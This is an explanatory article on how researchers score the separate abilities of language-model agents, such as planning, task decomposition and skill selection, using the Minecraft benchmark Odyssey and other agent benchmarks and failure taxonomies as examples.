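# Measuring the separate abilities of language-model agents: planning, adapting to feedback, decomposing tasks, managing resources and choosing skills

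## What an agent does during a task and why its success rate hides the cause of failure

A language-model agent is a program that works toward a goal over several steps, with a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choosing each step. People use agents to write software, search the web, handle customer requests and play video games. Researchers usually test an agent by counting how many tasks it completes from a given set. But even a small task requires an agent to plan, split the work into parts, react when something goes wrong and avoid using up what it will need later. The count combines all these abilities, so researchers have tried to score them separately. The best-known list of them comes from Odyssey, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in the video game Minecraft.

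### Model, harness, tools and skills

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text, with no memory between calls and no means of acting. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The model receives the current state and picks an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the result goes into the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the allotted time runs out.

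The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the standing instructions (the prompt), runs the loop, and controls how much of the earlier record the model sees. A tool is an operation that the harness lets the model request, such as reading a file, running a command or, in a game, digging up a block. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, likewise states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

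A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can load and reuse. In Minecraft, it may be code that equips a pickaxe, finds the nearest iron ore and mines it. In office work, it may be written instructions for filling in a form. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a common format, a folder of instructions and scripts. At the start, the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill, and it reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. An agent's collection of skills, called its skill library, saves it from working out every procedure from scratch, but the agent can now also fail if the wrong skill is chosen.

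A run is one attempt at a task, with the full record of actions and results. Testers usually make several runs per task because language models don't behave identically every time. An agent's report at the end of a run can differ from what it achieved. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. End-to-end success is likewise judged by the final state of the world, and a run that doesn't complete the whole task counts as a failure, whatever the cause. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed.

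### Milking a cow

In Minecraft the player walks through a world of blocks, gathers materials and crafts them into tools. One of the Odyssey tasks is to milk a cow. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ODYSSEY*, describe it, the agent has two jobs at the same time: it has to watch for cows nearby and gather the materials for a bucket. It starts with an empty inventory, which is the game's list of what the player carries. A run that goes well looks roughly like this:

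1. The harness sends the model the goal, the nearby animals and blocks, and the inventory. There is a cow on the list of animals. There is no bucket in the inventory.
2. The model proposes making a bucket first. A bucket takes iron, so the agent needs iron ore, a pickaxe that can break the ore, and a furnace with fuel to smelt it.
3. For each of these jobs, the harness compares the model's wording with the descriptions in the skill library and returns the closest matches. The model picks one and the harness runs it.
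4. If a skill cannot run, its code returns a message. Liu and colleagues quote one from a different farming job: "No hoe in inventory. Craft a hoe first!" The model should change its next step to suit.
5. After each step the model receives the inventory from before and after, and judges whether the step worked.
6. With a bucket in its inventory, the agent walks up to the cow and runs the milking skill. A bucket of milk appears in the inventory, and the run counts as a success.

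Now take five agents that fail. These runs are invented, but none of them is far-fetched.

- One agent plans to find the cow, kill it and collect what it drops. Every step works, and the agent ends up with beef and leather. Its fault lies in goal planning, which means forming a sequence of steps that leads from the present state to the goal.
- Another sets out to make a bucket and splits the job into mining ore and crafting. It leaves out the smelting, and stands at the crafting table with raw ore until time runs out. That looks like poor task decomposition: splitting a task into smaller subtasks with the right dependencies between them.
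- A third tries to milk the cow straight away. A message comes back that there is no bucket. The agent tries again, gets the same message, and goes on like this to the end of the run. What it lacks is feedback adaptation, the ability to change a plan or action because of what the environment returned.
- Then there is the agent that mines just enough iron for a bucket and makes a sword out of it. There is no more ore within reach. Keeping track of limited means and allocating them sensibly is resource management.
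- The last one does everything right up to the bucket. It then loads the skill for collecting water, which also uses a bucket and has a similar description, and comes back with a bucket of water. This is an error of skill selection.

All five runs score zero. If each agent repeated its mistake in every run, a results table would show five success rates of 0%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the agents were alike. Mohammadi and colleagues report that task completion is still the main measure of agents, even though other researchers have noted that it gives little detail about failures, especially where most models score low.

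Reading the record of the run helps, but it can leave the cause of a failure unclear. The agent with the raw ore may be bad at splitting tasks, or it may split tasks well but not know that ore needs smelting. The record fits both explanations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general difficulty with language-model tests, and advises testing the background knowledge directly and adjusting the scores for it. Similarly, the agent that kept trying to milk without a bucket may have been bad at adapting to feedback, or the harness may have cut the error message out of the model's input, leaving the model nothing to adapt to. Other failures have nothing to do with ability, such as when there is no cow in the area.

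An early failure can also keep later abilities from being tested. An agent that never gets a bucket never has to choose between the milking skill and the water skill, so its score of zero is no evidence about its skill selection. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, call reaching such a point "exposure". They recommend reporting, alongside the overall success rate, how many runs reached the point where the ability matters and how many of those runs went on to succeed. Without the first figure, weakness in an early step can be mistaken for weakness in all the later ones.

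### When a success hides a weakness

A score of one can also mislead. The skill library in Odyssey contains skills that check their own prerequisites. If an agent calls the skill for mining a diamond and has no iron pickaxe, the code calls the skill for crafting one, which calls other skills in turn. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the agent doesn't need to do any additional planning. It does help the agent play the game, but it makes the library unsuitable for measuring planning. If a milking skill were built this way, the model would only have to write "milk cow" and the code would fetch the iron, smelt it and craft the bucket, so a model that couldn't plan would still pass.

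For the cow task and the other farming tasks, Liu and colleagues switched this mechanism off, so the agent has to plan the preparatory steps itself. But the path they list for the cow task has two steps, crafting a bucket and milking the cow, and the prompt gives the model that same order, "craft bucket" before "collect milk", as an example of how to plan. The model mostly has to get the iron and respond to what happens to be nearby. Success is therefore weaker evidence of goal planning than the task's description suggests.

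The same doubt applies to most agents. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calls it the attribution problem, because benchmarks measure what a model and a harness achieve together, and the harness may be supplying planning, repair, memory or a check that the work is complete. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) investigates this by dividing a planning harness into parts to see how much of the job they can do before the language model is needed. It seems unlikely that each harness adds a fixed bonus that one could subtract from the score. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the value of a harness depends on both the model and the task, and a model that does well in one harness can do much worse in another.

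Sometimes the test itself lets an agent succeed without the ability being measured. Suppose a chest beside the starting point contains a bucket. An agent that takes it and milks the cow has acted sensibly and earned its point, but it has not shown that it can obtain the iron to make a bucket. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability.

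### Abilities are inferred

The record of a run contains messages, requests to run skills, error texts and changes in the inventory. An ability such as task decomposition is some property of the agent that would explain a pattern in this record, and nobody observes it directly.

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in their test performance. On their account, a construct gets its content from predictions that a person with the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. The idea applies fairly easily to agents. An agent that is good at task decomposition should include the smelting step when it makes a bucket or other iron tools, and should find the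 missing middle step in tasks that don't involve iron. If it gets only the bucket right, the better explanation is that it has memorized a recipe.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A planning test has low construct validity if a good score could as easily come from a helpful prompt, a memorized recipe or a lucky start as from good planning.

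Many researchers skip this question. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so they take a model's high score on mathematics problems to show a general ability in mathematics. The same mistake is easy to make with agent benchmarks, by labelling a task "planning" and treating the success rate as a measure of planning ability. The cow task shows how much else can affect that rate.

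### What separate scores are for

The most practical reason to know why an agent failed is to fix it. If the agent chooses the wrong skill, a developer might rewrite the description of the water skill so it no longer resembles the milking skill. Anthropic advises skill authors to take particular care over names and descriptions, because the model relies on them when deciding whether to load a skill. An agent that repeats a failed action might need a harness that puts the error message where the model will use it. Neither change would help the agent that made its iron into a sword. Anthropic generally advises developers to run an agent on representative tasks first, find the specific gaps, and then write skills for them. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark designers measure each component separately when the thing they want to measure has several.

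Separate scores should also help predict how an agent will do on new tasks. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counselor often has to forecast behavior in situations for which nobody has checked the test, and can do so only through a general construct. People face the same problem when they give an agent a new task. Shearing a sheep, for example, requires shears, which are also made of iron. The agent that wasted its iron will probably fail at this too, while the one that confused milk with water may well succeed. Nobody could predict either result just from knowing that both agents had a 0% success rate on the cow task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) develops this approach for language models. It describes each task by its demands and each model by its abilities, then matches the two to predict performance on new tasks, including kinds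 of task that were not in the original data. Its evidence concerns models rather than agents, so it doesn't show whether such profiles work equally well when a harness does part of the job.

Finally, people want to know what a system could do without one particular weakness. A low success rate may mean that an agent is bad at everything the task requires, or that it is good at nearly all of it and blocked by a single obstacle. The difference matters if a developer, or a user with a better harness, can soon remove that obstacle. An experiment can test for this by removing the suspected obstacle, for example by giving the agent a bucket and seeing whether it gets the milk. Shao, Fang and colleagues use a stricter version, which they call a rescue. At a set moment in the run, the agent receives a message with information aimed at one suspected obstacle. In a matched run, it receives a message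 of the same length with no useful information. If only the useful message gets the agent past the obstacle, the diagnosis has some support. They also warn that the main source of failure can shift between model generations, so a diagnosis needs repeating whenever the model changes.

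## How lists of agent abilities are drawn up

The five failed attempts at milking a cow suggested five abilities, but another reader of the same records might merge goal planning with task decomposition, or add an ability to notice when to ask the user for help. Researchers have based their lists on four different things: the steps of a tool call, broad categories of thinking, failures found in real runs, and the parts of an agent program. This choice largely determines what a developer can learn from a low score.

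### The steps of a tool call

To use a tool, a model has to decide what to do next, pick the tool, fill in its parameters (inputs such as a city or a date) and read the result. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *T-Eval*, turned these steps into six abilities, each with its own test:

- Plan: given a question and a set of tools, the model writes out the whole sequence of calls in advance. For a question about the weather a month ago, it has to look up today's date before it can query the weather tool.
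- Reason: given the correct steps so far, it writes down what should happen next.
- Retrieve: it names the tool for the next step.
- Understand: it fills in the parameters for that tool.
- Instruct: told which tool and which parameters to use, it writes the request in the required format.
- Review: it reads a tool's response and decides whether the call achieved its purpose. If not, it picks one of four kinds of error.

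Partway through a task, the model continues from a reference solution, not its own earlier work, so a mistake at one step can't affect the next or prevent it from being tested. The tool responses are also recorded, so a web service outage doesn't lower a model's score. Chen and colleagues drew the benchmark's 23,305 test cases from 553 questions and their solutions.

The plan score shows what such a test rewards. For every planned call *i* and every reference call *j*, a program computes a similarity

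S(i, j) = 0.75 × sim(toolᵢ, toolⱼ) + 0.25 × sim(parametersᵢ, parametersⱼ),

where "sim" measures how close two pieces of text are in meaning. Pairs that score above 0.7 can count as matches. The program pairs up the calls and finds the longest series of matches that comes in the same order in both plans. If that series has length *l*, then precision *p* is *l* divided by the number of planned calls, recall *r* is *l* divided by the number of reference calls, and the score is 2pr/(p + r). Suppose a model plans five calls, the reference has four, and three of them match in order. Then p = 0.6, r = 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A plan that would reach the answer with different tools scores badly even if it would work.

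T-Eval comes in an easy version, in which the model answers in loose text, and a harder one that requires JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. The text version isolates the abilities better, because a model that has to name a tool is given the correct thought, and a model that has to fill in parameters is given the correct tool as well. In the JSON version the model produces thought, tool and parameters in one answer, and the reason, retrieve and understand scores all come from that answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model that Chen and colleagues tested in December 2023, scored 92.6 out of 100 on retrieve in text and 11.0 in JSON. The drop presumably came from having to use the format and work without the correct thought, rather than from getting worse at choosing tools, but the effects of the two changes can't be separated from the score.

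Researchers were still using T-Eval in 2025, for instance to evaluate a training method in *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025). The gap between text and JSON scores had narrowed for newer small models but remained. *ToLeaP* (2025) lists retrieve scores of 93.6 in text and 62.5 in JSON for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Other researchers who start from tool use divide the sequence differently. *ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists five abilities: keeping to the format, understanding what the user wants, planning, tool selection and organizing the final answer. Its "tool selection" covers both choosing a tool and setting the parameters, which T-Eval scores separately. *ToolEyes* also does without reference solutions, because many tasks have several equally good ones (an agent that needs the weather in two cities can look up either city first).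 To score planning, GPT-4 rates the agent's written thoughts. This is fairer to unusual solutions, but it makes the score depend on GPT-4's judgment and on how well the agent explains itself.

*Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the UltraTool benchmark, lists six abilities. Four are planning, noticing whether a step needs a tool, choosing the tool, and filling in its parameters. The other two are noticing that none of the available tools will do and describing a new one that would. T-Eval can't test these two because the right tools always exist for its questions. A program sampled two or three tools and had GPT-3.5 write a question requiring all of them. Huang and colleagues began with questions from experts in more than 20 fields, such as flights and hotels, and then worked out which tools the answers would need.

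### Broad categories of thinking

A list can also start from words that people use for human thought. *MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, tests understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving and self-correction. In mathematics, for example, it is designed to distinguish a misread question from a bad strategy or a calculation error. Its 20 tasks, with 3,220 prompts in all, cover tool use, ordering tool calls, data science, programming contests and mathematics.

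Such broad abilities don't correspond to separate steps, so Yin and colleagues had to build tasks to isolate them. For planning, they split the work between two models. A planner writes a high-level strategy, under instructions not to hint at the solution, and a solver then receives the problem and the strategy. If only the planner changes and the solver stays the same (a version of GPT-4 in the programming tasks), any difference in results should come from the planning. To measure problem-solving, they kept the planner fixed and changed the solver. For understanding, they had a model reword easy mathematics problems to make them harder to read without changing the mathematics. For self-correction in tool use, they replaced a tool's response with a temporary error or introduced a mistake into an earlier call, then checked whether the model made the right call next.

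Separating the planner from the solver did show that plans matter. On the mathematics problems, a high-quality plan raised the score of the model Command R from 8% to 33%. This result is consistent with two explanations. Command R may have been much worse at planning than at carrying out plans, or a good strategy for a mathematics problem may already contain a good part of the solution, whatever instructions the planner is given.

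The separation of reasoning from planning is much weaker. Both scores use the same planner tasks in programming and mathematics. They differ only in the prompts for a multiple-choice task about the order of tool calls. The questions are the same, but the "reasoning" prompt invites the model to explain its thinking, while the "planning" prompt tells it to be concise. Unsurprisingly, the two scores were less than seven points apart for all 18 models, and equal for Claude 3 Haiku. The two columns in the results mostly report one measurement, although a reader would assume they represent two abilities. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the abilities.

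Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem for much longer, and some researchers would like to borrow their lists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used theory of human intelligence with three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level consists of broad abilities like reasoning, working memory and processing speed, each a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a single general factor, which accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one ability to do well on the others. The model treats planning as one of the narrow tasks within reasoning, so one of MMAU's two columns would be part of the other.

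Freiesleben recommends that researchers write down how they expect the abilities to relate to each other before they build any test. Otherwise a test of "reasoning" may include only the kinds of reasoning for which data happened to be available. The recommendation follows Cronbach and Meehl's account of constructs, and it should be easier to follow with language models than with people, since researchers can give one model any number of tests.

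It is less clear whether the human network is the right one. Freiesleben grants that it describes human cognition and that language models' abilities may turn out to be related differently, but would still start with it, partly because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. That seems a good reason to use the word carefully but a weaker reason to adopt the list, because if the abilities are related differently in language models, a familiar label will lead readers to expect connections that aren't there. It's also hard to see where the human network would place some of what agents do, such as choosing one of forty installed skills from a one-line description.

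### Failures in real runs

Researchers can read failed runs and sort what went wrong instead of deciding in advance what agents need. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft in *AgentRx*, using runs from three settings: customer service for a shop, troubleshooting of cloud services, and open-ended web and file tasks. Three annotators went through the runs step by step, marking and briefly describing every failure, including those from which the agent later recovered. Then they identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. They compared their descriptions and merged them into broader categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. They then froze the definitions and used them to label the remaining runs, including 45 from other researchers' collections to check that the categories worked outside the three original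 settings.

The final list has nine categories. Some describe faults in the agent, such as departing from the plan, inventing information or misreading a tool's output. Others describe problems outside the agent, such as a failed connection or a request that no available tool can fulfil. A list made only of abilities would have no category for these outside problems, so someone using it would probably blame a server error on the agent's planning.

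Such a list depends heavily on which runs are studied. Missing information from the user was the critical failure in a third of the failed customer service runs and in none of the web and file runs. Safety or access restrictions blocked the agent in a fifth of the web and file runs but never in customer service. If Barke and colleagues had studied only the customer service runs, they might not have had a category for blocked access. They warn that a list can miss the same things as the benchmarks it is based on.

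To see whether different people would apply the categories in the same way, they had three annotators label the same 30 runs independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The three pairs of annotators reached 0.87, 0.90 and 0.93, which is very high. But all 30 runs came from the settings that had shaped the categories, so agreement on runs from other settings could be lower. Annotation was also slow, taking 20 minutes or more per run on average and over 60 hours in total.

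*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) combines a list of decisions with a list of failures. At any point, an agent should choose between acting, asking for missing information, refusing, stopping, confirming a sensitive step with the user, and recovering from a problem. The nine types of failure are misreading the goal, choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong argument or target, misreading a result, breaking a constraint, failing to recover from a mistake, carrying on past a sensible stopping point, trusting malicious outside content, and working from stale or contaminated memory.

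These nine categories differ from AgentRx's by more than the small changes of wording that Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe. AgentRx as published has no category for looping, contaminated memory or malicious content, and AgentAtlas has none for failed connections or for requests that no tool supports. So the high agreement between AgentRx's annotators is not evidence that people would agree on AgentAtlas's categories.

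### What happens when the list is hidden

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the effect of the list itself. They gave eight models 400 short written traces of agent runs and asked them to diagnose each one. In one condition, the model picked a category from the list in the prompt. In the other, the model described the problem in its own words without a list, and a program assigned the description to a category, with a second language model as a fallback.

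The eight models labelled between 69% and 95% of the traces correctly with the list, and between 54% and 62% without it. The drop ranged from about 15 points for gpt-oss-20B to 40 points for Gemma-4-26B. Without the list, gpt-5.4-mini moved from seventh place to first, but those scores are so close together that their order means little. On a separate set of 684 short situations, in which the models had to choose between the six decisions, hiding the list lowered scores by only 1 to 11 points.

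Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that when the prompt lists the categories, a diagnosis score measures the help in the prompt more than the model's capability. At the least, two diagnosis scores are comparable only if both prompts showed the categories or both hid them. But some of the drop may be due to the list itself. A model can describe a failure quite accurately and still have its description sorted into the wrong category if two categories are similar. For example, an agent that repeats a failed call could be "looping" or "failing to recover". Words such as "ask" and "refuse" are less ambiguous, which might be why the scores for decisions dropped so little. The program that sorted the free descriptions also misclassified an estimated 3–5% of them.

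A more serious problem is that a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the traces and all the correct answers, and no human checked a sample. A high score with the list may partly mean that a model labels things the way Opus does. AgentRx, by contrast, used real runs that humans had labelled. Barke and colleagues had GPT-5 diagnose failed runs with the nine categories in the prompt. Even in its best configurations, with extra evidence about rules the agent had broken, it matched the human category in only 47% of customer service runs, 46% of web and file runs and 66% of cloud runs. The categories are different, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a score of 90% or more on model-written traces is weak evidence that a model can diagnose real ones.

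### The parts of an agent program

A developer who has built an agent out of separate modules can name an ability after each one. CapaBench does this with its four modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and some entries in Odyssey's list, such as skill retrieval and self-validation, also correspond to steps in its harness. Suppose an agent for the cow task has a planner, which writes the steps, and an actor, which carries them out. The developer can put a different model into the planner and see whether more runs succeed. This makes the list very practical, because the developer can change the module behind every entry. But a module may do more or less than its name suggests. If the planner leaves out smelting the iron and the actor does it anyway, the run succeeds and the planner looks better than it is. Many agents also consist of one model in a loop, with no separate modules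 to name abilities after.

### The same word for different things

Since each list has its own starting point, the same word can stand for quite different behavior.

| Word | Where it appears | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | T-Eval, by Chen and colleagues | Writing the full sequence of tool calls in advance, with the tools in view |
| Planning | UltraTool, by Huang and colleagues | Splitting a goal into a tree of subtasks in plain language, before seeing any tools |
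| Planning | ToolEyes, by Ye and colleagues | Summing up the present state and working out what to do next, during the run |
| Planning | MMAU, by Yin and colleagues | Writing a strategy for another model to carry out, or picking the right order of tools from a set of options |
| Planning | Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, as described by Freiesleben | A narrow task within reasoning, such as a search over several steps |
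| Retrieval | T-Eval | Naming the next tool from those described in the prompt |
| Retrieval | Odyssey | Finding skills in a library |
| Retrieval | ToolEyes | Getting documents and other information out of databases (a type of task, not an ability) |
| Retrieval | Cattell-Horn-Carroll model | Recalling something from long-term memory |
| Understanding | T-Eval | Filling in a tool's parameters |
| Understanding | MMAU | Following complex instructions, grasping the user's intent, reading statistics and images |

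UltraTool's planning score measures task decomposition, while in T-Eval a model can get full marks for planning without naming any subtasks. So one model can lead on UltraTool's planning and another on T-Eval's without the results conflicting. T-Eval's "retrieve" is closer to what skill researchers would call selection, because the candidates are already in the prompt. A good "retrieve" score is therefore not evidence that the model could find the right skill among thousands.

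### Judging a list

A good list should cover what makes agents succeed or fail, but none of these does so completely. T-Eval has no entry for asking the user a question or for managing a budget. Yin and colleagues say that MMAU still needs retrieval, memory and sequential decision-making. Lists drawn from real failures should cover more of these things. Barke and colleagues checked this by applying their categories to 1,022 runs that other researchers had collected for MAST, an older list of failures in systems of several agents. In 7.6% of those runs, the diagnosis was a category with no counterpart in MAST. Still, a list of failures covers only what agents get wrong at the time. If all the agents in a sample manage their resources well, resource management won't appear on the list, even though they all depend on it.

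The abilities on a list should also not overlap, or the same weakness will count twice. MMAU's reasoning and planning categories overlap, and one garbled answer in the JSON version of T-Eval can lower three scores. AgentRx avoids double counting by giving each critical failure exactly one label. For example, annotators decide whether an agent departed from a good plan or made a bad one by checking whether the plan was correct. These rules keep the labels distinct, but showing that the underlying abilities are separate requires examining how scores vary across many models.

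Each ability on a list should have something observable that would count as evidence of it. T-Eval meets this standard well because each ability has its own output and a reference answer to compare it with, though for "reason" the comparison only measures how closely the model's sentence resembles the reference sentence. ToolEyes is weaker because its planning score relies on what the agent wrote about its thinking, and an agent can plan well but explain itself badly. The broad abilities in the human model can't be observed directly, so they can be tested only once someone has chosen the tasks that fall under them.

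Finally, different people should reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Of these lists, only AgentRx has strong agreement, and only between people. When GPT-5 did the labelling instead, about half of the categories it assigned were wrong in two of the three original settings. AgentAtlas has no human labels to compare with. Human annotators reviewed T-Eval's reference solutions, which helps ensure that the answers are correct but doesn't show that two people would assign the same failure to the same ability.

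### Do the lists just describe software?

One could object that these lists reflect how their authors build agents more than what agents can do. Chen and colleagues, for example, produced T-Eval's reference solutions with a program that had a planner to decide the next step, an executor to call the tool and a reviewer to check the response. The benchmark then tests planning, tool calling and reviewing. An agent that writes one short script to call four tools and combine their results may solve the task well, but it would not produce a separate thought, tool choice and review for each call. To be scored on T-Eval, it would have to work in an unfamiliar way. A list taken directly from an agent's modules is even more open to this objection. Huang and colleagues avoid part of it by asking for the plan before showing any tools, although they still assume that a good agent plans first and acts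 afterwards.

The usual reply is that a list is justified if it helps people find and fix problems, even if it doesn't describe what is really inside a model. Freiesleben similarly argues that capability words in general are justified if they help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them. This seems right for a developer with a particular agent. If the agent has a planner and a reviewer, a list with those two entries helps the developer find the part that needs work, and it hardly matters that another team would divide the abilities differently.

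The reply doesn't cover every use of the scores, though. Someone who says that one model plans better than another, without mentioning a harness, is making a prediction about agents with quite different designs. That prediction is justified only if the planning score remains valid when the software changes, and the list's usefulness to the team that wrote it is no evidence that it does. Even the claim that a list is useful for diagnosis needs testing. If a low score points to the planner as the cause of failures, improving the planner should raise the success rate more than the same effort spent elsewhere.

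## The eight abilities of the Odyssey benchmark and what its tasks measured

Most of Odyssey's eight abilities correspond to a job in a single agent program, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2024. The program uses a language model in three roles: a planner that sets subgoals, an actor that chooses a skill for each subgoal, and a critic that judges the result.

### The planner, the actor and the critic

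The planner's input includes the goal, the agent's health and hunger, its surroundings, its inventory and the tasks it has completed or failed. Before a fight, the planner writes a complete list of equipment to craft. In farming and free exploration, it proposes one subgoal at a time, such as "craft bucket", and receives updated input before proposing the next.

To find the actor a skill, the program then prompts the language model to describe how to accomplish the subgoal in Minecraft. A much smaller model turns the resulting text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares this vector with those of all the skill descriptions and takes the five most similar skills (ten, according to the paper's appendix). The actor reads their descriptions and has to name one, even if none fits.

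After the skill's code runs, the critic receives the inventory from before and after, the nearby blocks and the log. It reasons about the outcome, outputs true or false for whether the subgoal succeeded, and writes a critique if it failed. An agent that fails to get milk may lack a bucket or have found no cow, and the critique should distinguish the two because they call for different next steps. The actor receives the critique when it next chooses a skill.

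The library contains 40 primitive and 183 compositional skills. Primitive skills are basic operations such as mining a block or crafting an item. Eight of them deal with positions, such as walking to given coordinates, which matters because the agent receives text and no images. Compositional skills combine primitive ones into larger procedures. Mining a diamond takes 13 skills, starting with wooden tools.

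Much of this design comes from *Voyager* (2023), an earlier Minecraft agent that ran on GPT-4. It chose its own tasks, wrote code to carry them out, and revised the code after errors. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a critic agent checked every task, and working solutions went into a skill library for later use. Liu and colleagues built on Voyager's code and kept its 18 primitive skills, but they supply the whole library ready-made. A model only has to pick a skill by name, so it can play even if it can't write working code.

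### The eight abilities

The table gives each ability as Liu and colleagues use it, with the part of the program that does the work.

| Ability | What it covers | Part of the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-based planning | Forming a complete plan for a given goal | Planner |
| Feedback-based planning | Making or changing a plan in response to the surroundings or an earlier result | Planner, with the current state or a comment on the last fight |
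| Exploratory planning | Choosing the next objective when nobody has set a goal | Planner, with a prompt that asks for new and varied tasks |
| Task decomposition | Breaking a high-level goal into subgoals that each match a skill | Planner, plus the code in the library that handles prerequisites |
| Resource management | Finding and using materials, and deciding what to do with them first | No separate part; the planner sees the inventory |
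| Skill retrieval | Finding and applying the skills that a situation calls for | Similarity search, then the actor |
| Self-reflection | Working out why a task failed and suggesting a better strategy | Critic, or a separate comment after a fight |
| Self-validation | Confirming, without an outside check, that an action achieved its purpose | Critic |

Goal-based planning is the same as goal planning in the earlier examples, and feedback-based planning is close to feedback adaptation. The planner appears in the first five rows, so a developer who knew the planner was at fault still wouldn't know which of those five abilities was weak.

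"Skill retrieval" covers finding candidate skills and choosing one of them. The small text-comparison model finds the candidates, and it stays the same whichever language model fills the other roles. The language model under test influences the search through its answer to the question about the subgoal, and then makes the final choice. A better result could therefore come from a better-worded query, better skill selection, or both.

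Self-validation is also narrower than its name suggests, because much of it consists of simple lookups that the critic is instructed to make. After a crafting task, the critic only checks whether the item is in the inventory or among the equipment. After hoeing, it checks whether there is farmland nearby. A critic that followed these instructions perfectly would wrongly pass an agent that already had a crafting table and failed to make another, or one that failed to hoe anything but was standing next to a village field.

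### Four types of task

In the single-round long-term planning task, the agent usually has to prepare for a fight with one or more monsters. It starts with nothing, and its plan may contain only items to craft: a sword in one of four materials, and a helmet, chestplate, leggings and boots, each in iron or diamond. With at most one of each, it can choose from 5 × 3⁴ = 405 sets of equipment, including the empty set. Better equipment takes longer to make, and the planner is supposed to win in the shortest time. The model also decides which monster to fight first. Code does the fighting by finding the nearest monster and attacking it with the best sword available. Two tasks without monsters, cooking meat and raising animals, also belong to this type.

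The multi-round version repeats a fight, normally three times. Between rounds, the model comments on the previous fight, and the planner uses the comment to write a new list. The planner should cut back after a win and get better equipment after a defeat.

The dynamic-immediate planning task consists of farming jobs, such as milking a cow. The agent plans step by step and has to use whatever is nearby. To cook meat, for example, it can use a pig, a chicken, a sheep or a cow. In the autonomous exploration task, the agent's only goal is to discover and do as many different things as possible. The task measures the number of different items the agent obtains, the number it crafts, the recipes and achievements it unlocks, and the distance it travels.

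Liu and colleagues mark which abilities each type of task requires. The nine-page version of the paper that appeared at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2025 omits these markings, but the longer version has them:

| Ability | Single-round long-term | Multi-round long-term | Dynamic-immediate | Autonomous exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-based planning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | × |
| Feedback-based planning | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
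| Exploratory planning | × | × | × | ✓ |
| Task decomposition | ✓ | ✓ | × | × |
| Resource management | × | × | ✓ | ✓ |
| Skill retrieval | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Self-reflection | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Self-validation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Even if every mark were correct, three of the rows are identical, which limits what anyone could infer from the results about those abilities.

### Results with the models of 2024

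All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, and MineMA-8B, the same model further trained on more than 390,000 questions and answers about Minecraft that GPT-3.5 generated from the game's wiki. For comparison, they ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4, which they estimated would have cost thousands of dollars per experiment. They ran each long-term task eight times with each of the two 8B models and three times with Voyager.

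| Task | LLaMA-3-8B | MineMA-8B | Voyager with GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 zombie | 4/8 | 8/8 | 3/3 |
| 1 skeleton | 4/8 | 8/8 | 2/3 |
| 1 enderman | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/3 |
| 1 zombie and 1 spider | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/3 |
| 1 zombie and 1 skeleton | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 3 zombies | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/3 |
| Cook meat | 1/8 | 2/8 | 0/3 |
| All 13 long-term tasks | 43/104 | 72/104 | 24/39 |

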